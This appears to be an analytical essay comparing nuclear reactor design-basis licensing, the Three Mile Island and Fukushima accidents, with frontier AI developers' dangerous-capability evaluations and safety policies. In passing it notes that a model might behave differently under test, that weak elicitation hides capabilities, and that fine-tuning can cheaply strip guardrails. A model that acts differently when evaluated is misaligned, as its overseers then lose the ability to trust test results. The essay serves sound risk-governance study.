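# Where the design-basis analogy breaks down for general-purpose AI systems

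## What a design basis is and what corresponds to it in AI

To get a licence for a nuclear power plant, the applicant must show by analysis that the plant would stay within stated limits during each of a fixed set of postulated events, such as a coolant pipe break, a pump seizure, or an earthquake of a given size at the site. These events and limits are the plant's design basis. Engineers build the plant to meet it, and the regulator checks the plant against it.

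Developers of general-purpose AI systems, meaning AI models that can do many kinds of task with the help of tools and surrounding software, have a practice that looks similar. Before releasing a model, they run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do something that would enable severe harm, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. If the results stay below a set level, the developer releases the model with ordinary precautions. If they don't, the developer's policy calls for stronger ones.

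Investigators of the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 found that satisfying the design basis had encouraged complacency, because people paid less attention to hazards it didn't cover. A suite of AI tests might have the same effect. But physicists understand a reactor core well, while nobody can tell what a trained model has learned to do simply by inspecting it. Unlike a pipe break, misuse of a model is deliberate, and a model might itself behave differently under test. Developers also update their systems every few months, while a reactor stays much the same for decades. Whether these differences make complacency more or less of a danger depends on exactly what in AI corresponds to the design basis, and the correspondence is looser than it first appears.

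### The regulatory terms

Section 50.2 of title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, under which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, defines "design bases" as the specific functions that a structure, system or component must perform, together with the values that designers choose as bounds for its controlling parameters. Those values can come from accepted engineering practice or from analysis of a postulated accident. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), a manual from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), quotes the definition in full. The legal term therefore applies to a piece of equipment. For example, a pump must deliver a certain amount of water at a certain pressure because the analysis of some accident relies on it. People more often use the singular, "design basis", for the whole set of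 events and limits behind such numbers, which is the sense that matters for the comparison with AI.

A design-basis accident is one accident on the list. NRC's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* describes it as a postulated accident that a facility must withstand without losing the systems necessary for public health and safety. *Accidents and Transients*, an explainer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives as examples the rupture of the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel, the ejection of a control rod, and the sudden seizure of the largest pump that circulates water through the core.

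Beyond-design-basis events are more severe than design-basis events, or combine failures in ways the design-basis list omits. The NRC's companion entry, *Beyond design-basis accidents*, describes accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Analysts still study these sequences to learn what a design can withstand, so in principle they are not neglected. But the plant's formal proof of safety depends on that judgement of probability.

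The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, explains that section 50.2 of the regulations uses the phrase "design basis events" to determine which equipment counts as safety-related but never defines the phrase. The events have traditionally come from chapter 15 of NUREG-0800, a review manual for NRC staff. This approach worked for large water-cooled reactors like those now running but can fit newer designs poorly. The proposed rule would define both design-basis and beyond-design-basis events, and draft guidance would sort events into the two classes largely by how often their initiating causes occur. The NRC's chairman hopes to have a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* in the trade magazine POWER.

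People add events to the list and remove them. The NRC says operating experience led it to consider two events outside the original set: a station blackout, in which a plant loses all alternating-current power, and a failure of the reactor to shut down automatically after an expected disturbance. The agency wrote separate requirements for each, with lighter regulatory treatment than a full design-basis event receives. The 2026 proposal would leave those two requirements alone. It could remove other events from consideration if no regulation names them and they turn out not to be credible. It would also drop the specific requirement to analyse control-rod ejection and rod drop, letting applicants propose a different accident in their place.

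The single-failure criterion requires safety systems to keep working when any one component fails in addition to the postulated event. The definition is in CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, an online copy of Appendix A to the NRC's licensing rules. A system meets the criterion if it keeps its function after the failure of any single active component (roughly, a part that has to move or switch, such as a pump or a valve) and also after the failure of any single passive component, such as a length of pipe. Several failures with one cause count as a single failure.

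The introduction to the appendix still describes the development of the criteria as "not yet complete" and lists open matters. One is whether designers need to assume single failures of passive parts in fluid systems. Another is the possibility of "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements", in which a backup fails for the same reason as the thing it backs up. The general rule does not settle these matters, so an applicant still has to consider them for its own plant.

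### One pipe break, from assumption to verdict

A water-cooled reactor needs water moving past its fuel even after shutdown, because radioactive products in the fuel keep giving off heat. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to replace it before the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, overheats. Section 50.46, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, sets out how an applicant must demonstrate that the system can do this. It is available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

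The applicant first assumes a break in the coolant system. The rule covers breaks up to the equivalent of a "double-ended rupture" of the system's largest pipe, in which the pipe is completely severed and water pours from both ends. The analysis assumes this rupture without requiring anyone to show that it is likely. Because the largest break does not always produce the hottest fuel, the applicant must also analyze enough breaks of different sizes and locations to give assurance that the worst one is included.

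Criterion 35 of Appendix A, in the copy that What is Nuclear hosts, requires the emergency cooling to work despite a single failure on top of the break. It must do so whether it has only the plant's own power or only grid power. Suppose the grid is down and one of two emergency diesel generators does not start. Every pump that depends on that generator is also lost, but this all counts as one failure because it has one cause. The other generator and its pumps must still provide enough cooling.

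The applicant then calculates how the reactor would behave during the accident, using an "evaluation model", which is one or more computer programs plus all their assumptions and input values. The applicant can model the physics realistically, in which case it must compare the model with experimental data, estimate the uncertainty and show a high probability that the result stays within the limits. Or it can use a model with features that another appendix to the rules specifies.

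Finally the applicant compares the result with fixed limits:

- The cladding may not get hotter than 2,200 °F, about 1,200 °C.
- Oxidation may nowhere exceed 17% of the cladding's original thickness.
- The reaction of cladding with water or steam may produce at most 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
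- Cooling must continue for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

A plant whose worst calculated break peaks at 2,110 °F passes on temperature, but at 2,210 °F it fails and the applicant has to change something. The rule also requires an operator who finds calculation errors that shift the peak temperature by more than 50 °F to report them within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action.

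*Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* (2026), a technical history of the rule, concludes that the limits on temperature and oxidation began as stand-ins for the fourth item, a core that water can still cool.

A pass therefore establishes fairly solidly, but only, that the protection holds for these breaks with one further failure. Criterion 35 does not cover a station blackout, in which the plant loses both the grid and its own generators. The NRC had to address that later in a separate rule.

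### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

AI developers have no equivalent of chapter 15 and write their own lists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies as of December 2025. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. Legislators and regulators have begun to support the practice. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Both let developers decide where to set these thresholds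 and tiers.

The work starts with threat models, which are plausible routes from what a model can do to a catastrophe. The three that METR finds most often are cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind says it identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for each.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows what a threshold looks like. In the version that METR surveyed, a model with "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced those risks. "Critical" capability means a qualitatively new kind of threat and requires safeguards even during development. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) meaningful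 help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could do with 2021 tools. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the full engineering of a biological threat through connected equipment with no human involved. The fixed year is sensible because if each new model were compared with its already capable predecessors, the measured help could look small every time.

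Someone then has to turn the sentence into tests. Anthropic's biological evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that the company has since replaced several times, give an idea of the range. METR describes uplift trials that measured how much access to the model helped novices, tests of how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark called LAB-Bench that checked its accuracy on biology questions. These tests are surrogates for an attack with a biological weapon, as cladding temperature is for a coolable core, but the link between a benchmark score and a real attack is much less direct.

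All such tests depend on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, further training and computing budget to bring out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation produces a low score that is falsely reassuring. Seven of the twelve policies in the survey include an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

Developers usually express the verdict as a judgement in words, without a numerical limit comparable to 2,200 °F. OpenAI concluded from its tests that models such as deep research, a web research agent released in early 2025, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. This is close to the wording of its High threshold, and it describes the models before OpenAI added mitigations. xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks, but METR notes that most other developers do not. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the understanding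 of these risks is still developing.

Developers report such findings in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release and describes its tests and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writer has to explain how the test results lead to that conclusion, while a system card can just report them.

### The two practices side by side

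The table compares the NRC's regulations with the company policies in METR's survey. How the rows are matched is a matter of interpretation.

| Nuclear licensing | General-purpose AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Postulated accident: the largest coolant pipe breaks | Threat scenario: a novice seeks help with a known pathogen | Similar in form, but each AI developer keeps its own list |
| Acceptance limit: cladding at 2,200 °F | Capability threshold: OpenAI's High level | Poorly: one limits the damage in an accident, the other marks a level of danger in the model |
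| Safety system: emergency core cooling | Safeguards: refusals, misuse filters, security around the model's weights | Fairly well |
| Single-failure criterion | No common rule | A gap on the AI side |
| Beyond-design-basis event | Threat outside the developer's list | Well, though the boundary varies by company |
| Safety analysis report, which the applicant submits to the NRC | System card or safety case | In content more than in legal force |

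Companies' lists differ in important ways. In METR's tabulation, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind covers similar ground and adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Meta lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. A campaign of mass manipulation by AI therefore falls within Google DeepMind's equivalent of the design basis but outside Meta's, even if their models have similar abilities. Two American nuclear plants of the same type would not normally differ over whether their design basis includes pipe breaks.

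The policies also have no shared single-failure rule, which would require the safeguards to still work with one of them disabled. METR identifies nine elements that recur across the policies, including security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting, and the timing of evaluations. This requirement is not among them, though individual developers may well test for it anyway.

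### Testing a protection and measuring a hazard

The poor match in the table's second row has larger consequences. The pipe-break analysis takes it as known that an uncooled core is dangerous. The analyst assumes a load, a severed pipe plus one more failure, and checks whether the protection can withstand it. In a capability evaluation, the evaluators are instead measuring the load. They push the model as hard as they can, often with its safeguards removed, to see how much harm it could enable.

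Nuclear licensing also has a step of that kind, but it comes earlier. Criterion 2 of Appendix A, in CustomsMobile's copy, requires designers to take account of the most severe earthquakes, floods and tsunamis on record for the site and its surroundings, with a margin for the limited accuracy and length of the records. Designers need an estimate of the wave's height before they can decide how high to build the wall. A dangerous-capability evaluation corresponds to the estimate of the wave, and a test of safeguards corresponds to the pipe-break calculation.

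For the biological scenario, such a test would start by assuming that the model can help a novice with a pathogen. The testers would specify an attacker's skills and available time, much as nuclear regulators define a "design basis threat" for site security. They would have this attacker use the deployed system, with its refusals and filters on, and record how much dangerous help gets through. A stricter version would first disable one filter, mirroring the single-failure criterion. The developer would then compare the result with a limit fixed beforehand, completing the same steps as in the pipe-break analysis.

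A good result means something different in each kind of test. A plant that passes its pipe-break analysis has an emergency cooling system, but a model that scores below a capability threshold may have no special safeguards against that threat, because the policy did not call for any. If the evaluators underestimated the model, perhaps through weak elicitation, there may be no specific safeguard to limit the harm. An error in a safeguard test is also bad, but it leaves a protection that is weaker than people thought, which is usually better than none.

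The analogy also gets closer as models improve. Below a capability threshold, a developer relies on the absence of the hazard, which no reactor operator can do. Above it, the developer relies on protections, as a reactor operator does. OpenAI's policy asks for "robust and effective safeguards" before the company deploys a model at the High level, and all twelve policies in METR's survey provide for deployment safeguards of some kind. Complacency below the threshold would mean concluding that a model cannot do something because the evaluators did not get it to. Above the threshold, people would trust protections that had held against a list of rehearsed attacks and stop thinking about other attacks. This second mistake is much nearer to the one that accident investigators found in the nuclear industry.

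## How passing the list led to complacency in the nuclear industry

On 28 March 1979, a few modest equipment failures at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania started what was then the worst accident in commercial nuclear power. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as it would through a small broken pipe. The emergency cooling system worked, but for more than two hours the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant. They cut back the emergency cooling, and the core suffered severe damage.

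The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. The commission therefore spent much of its report on why the operators, their managers and the NRC were so unprepared, which it attributed partly to engineers' choice of which accidents to study.

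### What the Kemeny Commission found

Regulators and manufacturers naturally began by asking what the worst possible equipment failure was, and they studied the break of a huge coolant pipe in great detail. According to the Kemeny Commission, this became a preoccupation, and people came to think that if they could control a large break, they need not worry about analysing "less important" accidents.

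Large and small breaks test different things. A large break needs a response so fast that only automatic equipment can provide it, while a small break develops much more slowly, and its outcome can depend on whether the operators understand what is happening. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. They could read the pressure and temperature, but no instrument directly showed that the combination meant the water was turning to steam. The Kemeny Commission suggested that the control room's designers had perhaps been thinking of large breaks, which leave operators no time to do much.

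The Kemeny Commission criticised the licensing process for requiring applicants to analyse accidents with a single failure but not accidents in which two components failed independently. Three Mile Island involved several failures. NRC reviewers also concentrated on equipment labelled "safety-related", which had to meet stricter requirements. According to the Commission, the relief valve did not have this label because the block valve behind it could stop the flow, and the block valve did not have it because the relief valve was in front of it.

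From 1975 the NRC considered requiring more instruments to help operators diagnose accidents. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, objected, arguing in part that such instruments would cover accidents beyond the design basis. On the day of the Three Mile Island accident, the control room could not display the full range of temperatures measured by the sensors in the core, which added to the confusion.

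The Kemeny Commission also wrote that the belief in the safety of nuclear plants "grew into a conviction". It attributed this to years of plant operation with no evidence that any member of the public had been hurt, although people often cite the passage as a finding about regulation. The Commission complained separately that the regulations had become so large and complex that complying with them took immense effort, and that people equated compliance with safety. False confidence therefore had at least two sources, and only the second involved passing a list.

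Warnings did reach the right organisations. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor's steam system, wrote a memo about an earlier accident in which operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He warned that the same mistake could lead to a very serious accident under other circumstances. He urged his company to give operators clear instructions, but no new instructions resulted.

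In 1978 an NRC inspector raised concerns about the same mistake, which operators had made in an incident at the Davis-Besse plant the previous September. After about five months without progress, he went directly to two of the agency's commissioners. They thought his complaint deserved more investigation, but he did not meet them until a week before the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's publication on Davis-Besse had listed the incident under "valve malfunction" and did not mention what the operators had done.

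### Pigford's objection

Thomas Pigford, one of the twelve commissioners, who chaired the nuclear engineering department at Berkeley, agreed with the report in general but thought several of its findings were misleading. In *Supplemental Views*, a statement printed with the report, he conceded that small breaks needed more analysis and planning. But he pointed out that the industry already knew such an accident was possible, and that engineers had analysed and predicted it before 1979.

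He also thought his colleagues had misunderstood the single-failure criterion. He said it requires an applicant to assume at least three failures, including the one that starts the accident and the loss of power. He disputed the point about instruments too, saying that their range was adequate but the control room displayed only part of it. Analysts are not allowed to assume that an active component will work during a postulated accident unless it is labeled "safety-related", so leaving a valve off the list should make the analysis more cautious.

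Pigford blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to learn from earlier incidents at other reactors. He agreed that the industry had got into the habit of merely complying with rules, but he blamed this mainly on the NRC's many technically unreasonable requirements and its reluctance to give credit for safety innovations.

If Pigford is right about small breaks, as the Babcock & Wilcox memorandum suggests, then the industry knew about this type of accident despite its reliance on the list. Its complacency was therefore not simply a failure to notice small breaks because nobody had required anyone to look for them. Analysts had not taken seriously enough the possibility that operators might defeat a working safety system. Pigford said so himself, though he considered this separate from the single-failure criterion.

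Engineers had analysed small breaks, but the results had little effect on training or control rooms, and the fascination with large breaks may be part of the reason. It is hard to say how large a part, because an industry that is bad at learning from its own incidents could make the same mistake without a design basis. Pigford noted that the investigation had never examined attitudes directly, so it could judge them only by what people had done. Three Mile Island is good evidence that analysing an accident doesn't ensure that anyone is ready for it, but weaker evidence that the list caused the neglect.

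### Fukushima and the size of the wave

The list for Fukushima Daiichi included a tsunami, but one far smaller than the tsunami that flooded the plant on 11 March 2011. The flooding caused a station blackout. In most of the units it also knocked out the battery power immediately, which left the operators with few working instruments and little control. Three reactor cores suffered serious damage.

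*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 study by the International Atomic Energy Agency, traces the estimates of tsunami height made before the accident. The main part of the site stood 10 m above a local reference sea level, and important seawater pumps stood at 4 m.

| Year | Basis of the figure | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tsunami from the 1960 Chile earthquake, as observed at a nearby port | 3.1 m |
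| 2002 | Japanese engineers' standard method | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima | up to 15.7 m |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1 m, with flooding up to 15.5 m |

International practice at the time was to start from historical records and, because these covered a short period, to increase the size of the largest recorded earthquake and assume it occurred at the closest plausible source. The original Japanese designers relied on historical records without making either adjustment.

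The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), ran 145 simulations using the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' standard method of 2002. The method used earthquakes from the historical record, which had no large one directly offshore from Fukushima, so none of the simulations included one. A government research body said that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along that stretch of the ocean trench. When TEPCO tested this assumption in 2008, it calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 m.

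TEPCO raised its pumps, or perhaps only their motors, in response to the lower figures, but took no interim measures against the higher one. According to the IAEA, this was because no such earthquake was on record, the whole industry had accepted the standard method, the national and prefectural disaster authorities had also left this source out, and Japanese seismologists did not think an earthquake above magnitude 9 was credible there. Researchers had also found traces of a great tsunami from the year 869, but TEPCO wanted more data before using them.

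These reasons had some merit. In 2006 TEPCO had presented a trial estimate that put the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 m at between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Safety analysts usually aim to cover events that recur about once in 10,000 years, so on that estimate the wave was too rare to plan for. TEPCO's position was weak because it judged the warning by the same method that the warning called into question. In 2009 the utilities asked the engineers' society to review its assumptions about earthquake sources, but the society had not finished when the tsunami came.

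The regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew that TEPCO was making new estimates but had not asked for them, and TEPCO never formally submitted them. When the estimate almost doubled in 2002, NISA took no action. Because TEPCO's changes were voluntary, nobody amended the licensing documents, and in March 2011 the plant's legal design basis was still a tsunami of 3.1 m.

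The Onagawa plant is about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi. When its operator got permission for the first unit in 1970, the design tsunami was only 2 to 3 m, but the plant stood on ground 14.8 m high. The 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 m there, and the reactors shut down safely. Onagawa's original design figure was as poor as Fukushima's, but the plant was protected because it stood much higher than that figure required.

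### An accident nobody was supposed to imagine

Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, wrote in his foreword to the study that people in Japan widely assumed their plants were so safe that an accident of this size was "simply unthinkable". World Nuclear News' *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano* (2015) reports that he also said operators accepted this assumption and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it.

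The detailed volumes support his account. Japan had no rules that required operators to consider events beyond the design basis. IAEA reviewers noted in 2007 that this was because preventive measures were thought to make the plants safe enough already. This is a clear case of people treating a pass as proof of safety. When other countries wrote rules about station blackouts, TEPCO and another utility, Kansai Electric, objected that putting blackouts in the design guide would be "going too far".

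The same thinking affected emergency drills. After an earthquake hit a different TEPCO plant in 2007, the prefecture of Niigata considered a drill that combined an earthquake with a nuclear emergency. NISA answered that such a combination was extremely unlikely. Other officials worried that the public might believe that natural disasters cause nuclear accidents. The prefecture held a drill with heavy snow in place of the earthquake.

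But not everyone involved was complacent. After the accident TEPCO admitted it had feared losing its permit, or having to shut down for a long time, if it acknowledged that events beyond the design standards were possible. People who keep quiet about a risk for fear of a shutdown are still paying attention to it. NISA similarly worried that stricter rules would make the public think existing plants were unsafe. Passing the list can therefore also do harm by discouraging additions to it. Once a company has told its neighbours that a plant is safe because it meets its design basis, any addition looks like an admission that the plant was unsafe.

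The IAEA also warns about hindsight. TEPCO re-evaluated the tsunami height at least five times, which suggests it had given the subject some thought. Few countries had prepared for several reactors failing at once.

### How much of the risk lies outside the list

The US National Academies, Congress's scientific advisers, concluded after Fukushima that four decades of analysis and experience show that beyond-design-basis accidents clearly dominate the risk of core damage, according to Power Magazine's *NAS panel criticizes basics of U.S. nuclear safety approach*. Such accidents can result from several human and equipment failures together, violations of operating rules, or extreme natural events. The committee called the traditional approach to regulation "clearly inadequate" for preventing core melts.

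World Nuclear News' *US report urges focus on 'extreme' events* says the three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, all began with beyond-design-basis events. Whether that is true of Three Mile Island depends on how the accident is described. Engineers had analysed leaks like the one that occurred there, as Pigford said, but the licensing analysis had not covered a leak in which the operators also cut back the cooling.

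The original list left out station blackouts. The IAEA cites an American study, first drafted in 1987, in which blackouts often accounted for close to half of the calculated risk of core damage at some plants.

If engineers succeed in building a plant to withstand every accident on a list, nearly all the remaining risk must come from accidents that are not on the list, even if the total is tiny. The Academies' finding therefore shows that the list is incomplete and that further work on the listed accidents would bring little benefit, but it does not show whether anyone had become complacent. The Nuclear Energy Institute even claimed that the report affirmed the industry's culture of safety.

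### Three repairs

The NRC had reached much the same view of the risk almost thirty years earlier. Its *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985) reports its staff's judgement that accidents beyond the design basis were the major risk to the public from accidental releases. The agency nonetheless concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk. These two views are consistent, because the largest part of a risk can still be small. But the conclusion meant that the agency would not simply extend the list of design-basis accidents. It withdrew a 1980 proposal for general rules on severe accidents and said it wanted to close the matter for existing plants unless new information came up.

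The NRC turned instead to searching for weaknesses through probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts work through many possible combinations of failures and estimate how likely each one is. It required such an assessment for new designs and planned a systematic examination of each existing plant. It had good reason to, because every assessment that operators had already done had exposed weaknesses more or less peculiar to the plant. Operators could generally fix these with cheap changes to procedures or minor changes to the design. This is some of the best evidence for the worry about complacency. The repairs were so cheap that cost can't be the main reason nobody had made them earlier, and ordinary licensing had not led anyone to look for the weaknesses.

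The second repair followed Fukushima. The NRC issued orders to American plants in March 2012, and its *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) later turned them into a general rule, section 50.155. The rule starts from the loss of a function and does not require a full list of possible causes. Under the eCFR text, operators must assume that a natural event has cut off all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water (or, in some newer designs, another normal means of removing heat). They must be able to keep the core and the spent fuel cool and the containment working, with off-site help for as long as necessary. A separate provision covers explosions and fires that destroy large areas of a plant.

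Portable pumps and generators are a sensible answer to an incomplete list, since an operator can use them whatever caused the blackout. But the rule still relies on the old list, because it requires "reasonable" protection of this equipment only against natural events as large as those in the plant's design basis. For Fukushima as licensed, this would have meant protecting the equipment against a tsunami of 3.1 m, though supplies from outside the flooded area might still have helped.

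An earlier draft went further, but according to NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis*, the commissioners removed requirements on updated estimates of each site's hazards. They also removed a requirement for drills, although the accompanying guidance still covers them. The commissioners were not unanimous about the final rule, which Exchange Monitor reported under the headline *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*.

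The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) had found a similar gap in the industry's plans for portable equipment. The plan for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania assumed that the station's batteries would survive, although the loss of batteries was one of the worst features of the Fukushima accident. The industry's guidance included ways to run one cooling system and read some instruments without batteries. The committee thought it was too early to judge how well the plans would work.

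The most recent fix changes licensing itself, but only for applicants who choose it. Part 53 of the NRC's regulations took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Part 53 keeps design-basis accidents and limits the radiation dose they could cause at the boundaries around a plant to 25 rem. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that applicants must also address other "licensing basis events". For these, they must show defence in depth (several independent layers of protection) and an appropriate level of safety by comprehensive measures of risk.

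The case for the licence thus includes rarer accidents, which it mostly left out under the traditional system. Analysts can still overlook an event or badly misjudge its probability, as TEPCO probably did in its 2006 estimate. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* notes that applicants may still use the older rules.

### The worry in five links

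No single investigation sets out the worry about complacency as one argument. The version here is assembled from the Kemeny Commission's findings, the IAEA's study, the Academies' report and the NRC's own policies. It has five links:

1. The list is incomplete: it leaves out some events that matter, or makes them too small.
2. People read a pass as proof that the plant is safe, when it proves only that the plant can withstand what is on the list.
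3. Effort leaves what is unlisted, or never reaches it.
4. People discount warnings that come from outside the list.
5. Correction comes late, often only after an accident.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Nobody disputes that the lists were incomplete, but every finite list is, and this does little harm where people keep looking beyond it. The evidence that people took passing the list to mean that a plant was safe is stronger for Japan than for the United States, where a good operating record had also made people confident. TEPCO's handling of the 15.7 m tsunami estimate closely fits the claim that people rejected warnings for being outside the design basis. The Babcock & Wilcox memorandum fits less well, because it seems to have got lost between organisations and there is no sign that anyone rejected it on those grounds.

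Late correction makes all the other links more dangerous because it gives mistakes more time to cause an accident. In 1991, seawater from a corroded pipe flooded a room with an emergency diesel generator at Fukushima's Unit 1. The IAEA argues that a proper analysis of flooding would have shown the need to protect the generators, batteries and switchgear in the lower parts of the turbine building, but they were still vulnerable twenty years after the leak.

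## Three views of what the differences imply

AI systems differ from reactors in ways that could help or hurt, so TEPCO's slow response to its own tsunami estimate doesn't show that AI developers will make the same mistake. Some researchers think the nuclear comparison is useful however large the differences are. One can also argue that AI developers have less to fear from complacency than TEPCO did, because they find and fix their mistakes sooner. Several critics of the developers suggest that they have more to fear, because nuclear engineers at least understood the hazards they listed. Few of these writers discuss the design basis itself, so connecting their arguments to it takes some interpretation.

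### The comparison remains useful despite the differences

Someone can defend the comparison without claiming that an AI model is much like a reactor. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. To critics who often object that the two technologies are too different, Hatz replies that close similarity matters when someone wants to copy a nuclear policy or institution directly, but that the analogy has other uses. Researchers can borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence. They can also use it to make bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting all dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Finally, they can draw cautionary lessons from it, for which "the differences are precisely what generate insight".

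Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, one of the works in the review, shows how a cautionary lesson can carry over to AI. Ord described how Soviet spies defeated the project's security. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, in the hope that secrecy will keep their rivals far behind. This lesson depends on whether AI companies can keep secrets better than Los Alamos did, not on the physics of the bomb. A warning about complacency can carry over too, because it concerns what people do after a machine has passed its tests.

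Much of the criticism of the analogy is about nuclear weapons, and most of it has little bearing on reactor safety. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten features that only AI has, such as falling cost and leadership by private companies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that AI has far more uses, needs no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium, and gains strategic value gradually, while a country either has the bomb or doesn't. These are good reasons to doubt that governments could stop AI from spreading, but they aren't evidence about whether a good test result makes people careless.

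But Klyman and Piliero do make one point that matters for the comparison with reactors. They note that people can cheaply remove a model's guardrails with a small amount of further training, and that little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Utilities do not face the equivalent risk of a stranger copying a reactor and removing its emergency cooling.

Hatz found that works on domestic safety regulation, the group closest to the design basis, are recent and quite optimistic. The writers mostly treat nuclear regulation as a model to adapt, though they don't always include the warning that came with the method. One proposal, for instance, would make developers show that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance, roughly as a reactor applicant does.

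In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare AI with civilian nuclear power rather than the nuclear arms race. They liken a reactor meltdown to a takeover by an AI system whose aims its developers did not intend. They cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so that serious problems persisted while companies complied with formal procedures. Kierans and colleagues warn that AI companies could fall into the same habit.

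As a remedy, Kierans and colleagues propose changing what companies document. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. They want the next version to describe how a company can record its active work on safety problems as well as its compliance, and to give specific guidance on avoiding strategic overlooking. Companies might have a financial reason to go along with this, because research they cite found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by their overall governance, not just by whether they meet the minimum rules.

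Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of critical systems, argued for nuclear-style regulation of AI in an October 2023 essay for TIME, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites that essay and argues the point more forcefully. It criticises AI developers for comparing the dangers of their technology to those of the nuclear age while discarding the risk thresholds established then. On this argument, anyone who thinks the dangers are comparable should accept comparable standards.

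Khlaaf and Myers West describe most clearly what those standards would involve when they discuss Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped invent quantitative risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he took to be the level of risk people normally accept in everyday life. He recommended a much lower target for designers. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk and let others decide how much is acceptable. AI developers currently do both when they write their own capability thresholds, and Khlaaf and Myers West want public bodies to take over deciding how much risk is acceptable.

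*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) takes a more selective approach. It recommends defence in depth for AI, and its opening example is a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the aircraft's break-up defeated two more, which left a single low-voltage switch to prevent a nuclear explosion.

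They think AI developers should take three principles from nuclear power: layers of protection should not all fail from the same cause, they should differ in design, and they should have backups. But they warn against copying the specific measures, for several reasons:

- Engineers can estimate how often a piece of hardware will fail. Software failures tend to come from faults in the system as a whole, a point that Ee and colleagues take from a report Khlaaf published in 2023, so their probability is harder to estimate.
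- Nuclear plants follow a few well-studied designs, and their accidents usually progress in the same way, from a melted core to the release of radioactive material. AI systems have many designs and many ways to fail.
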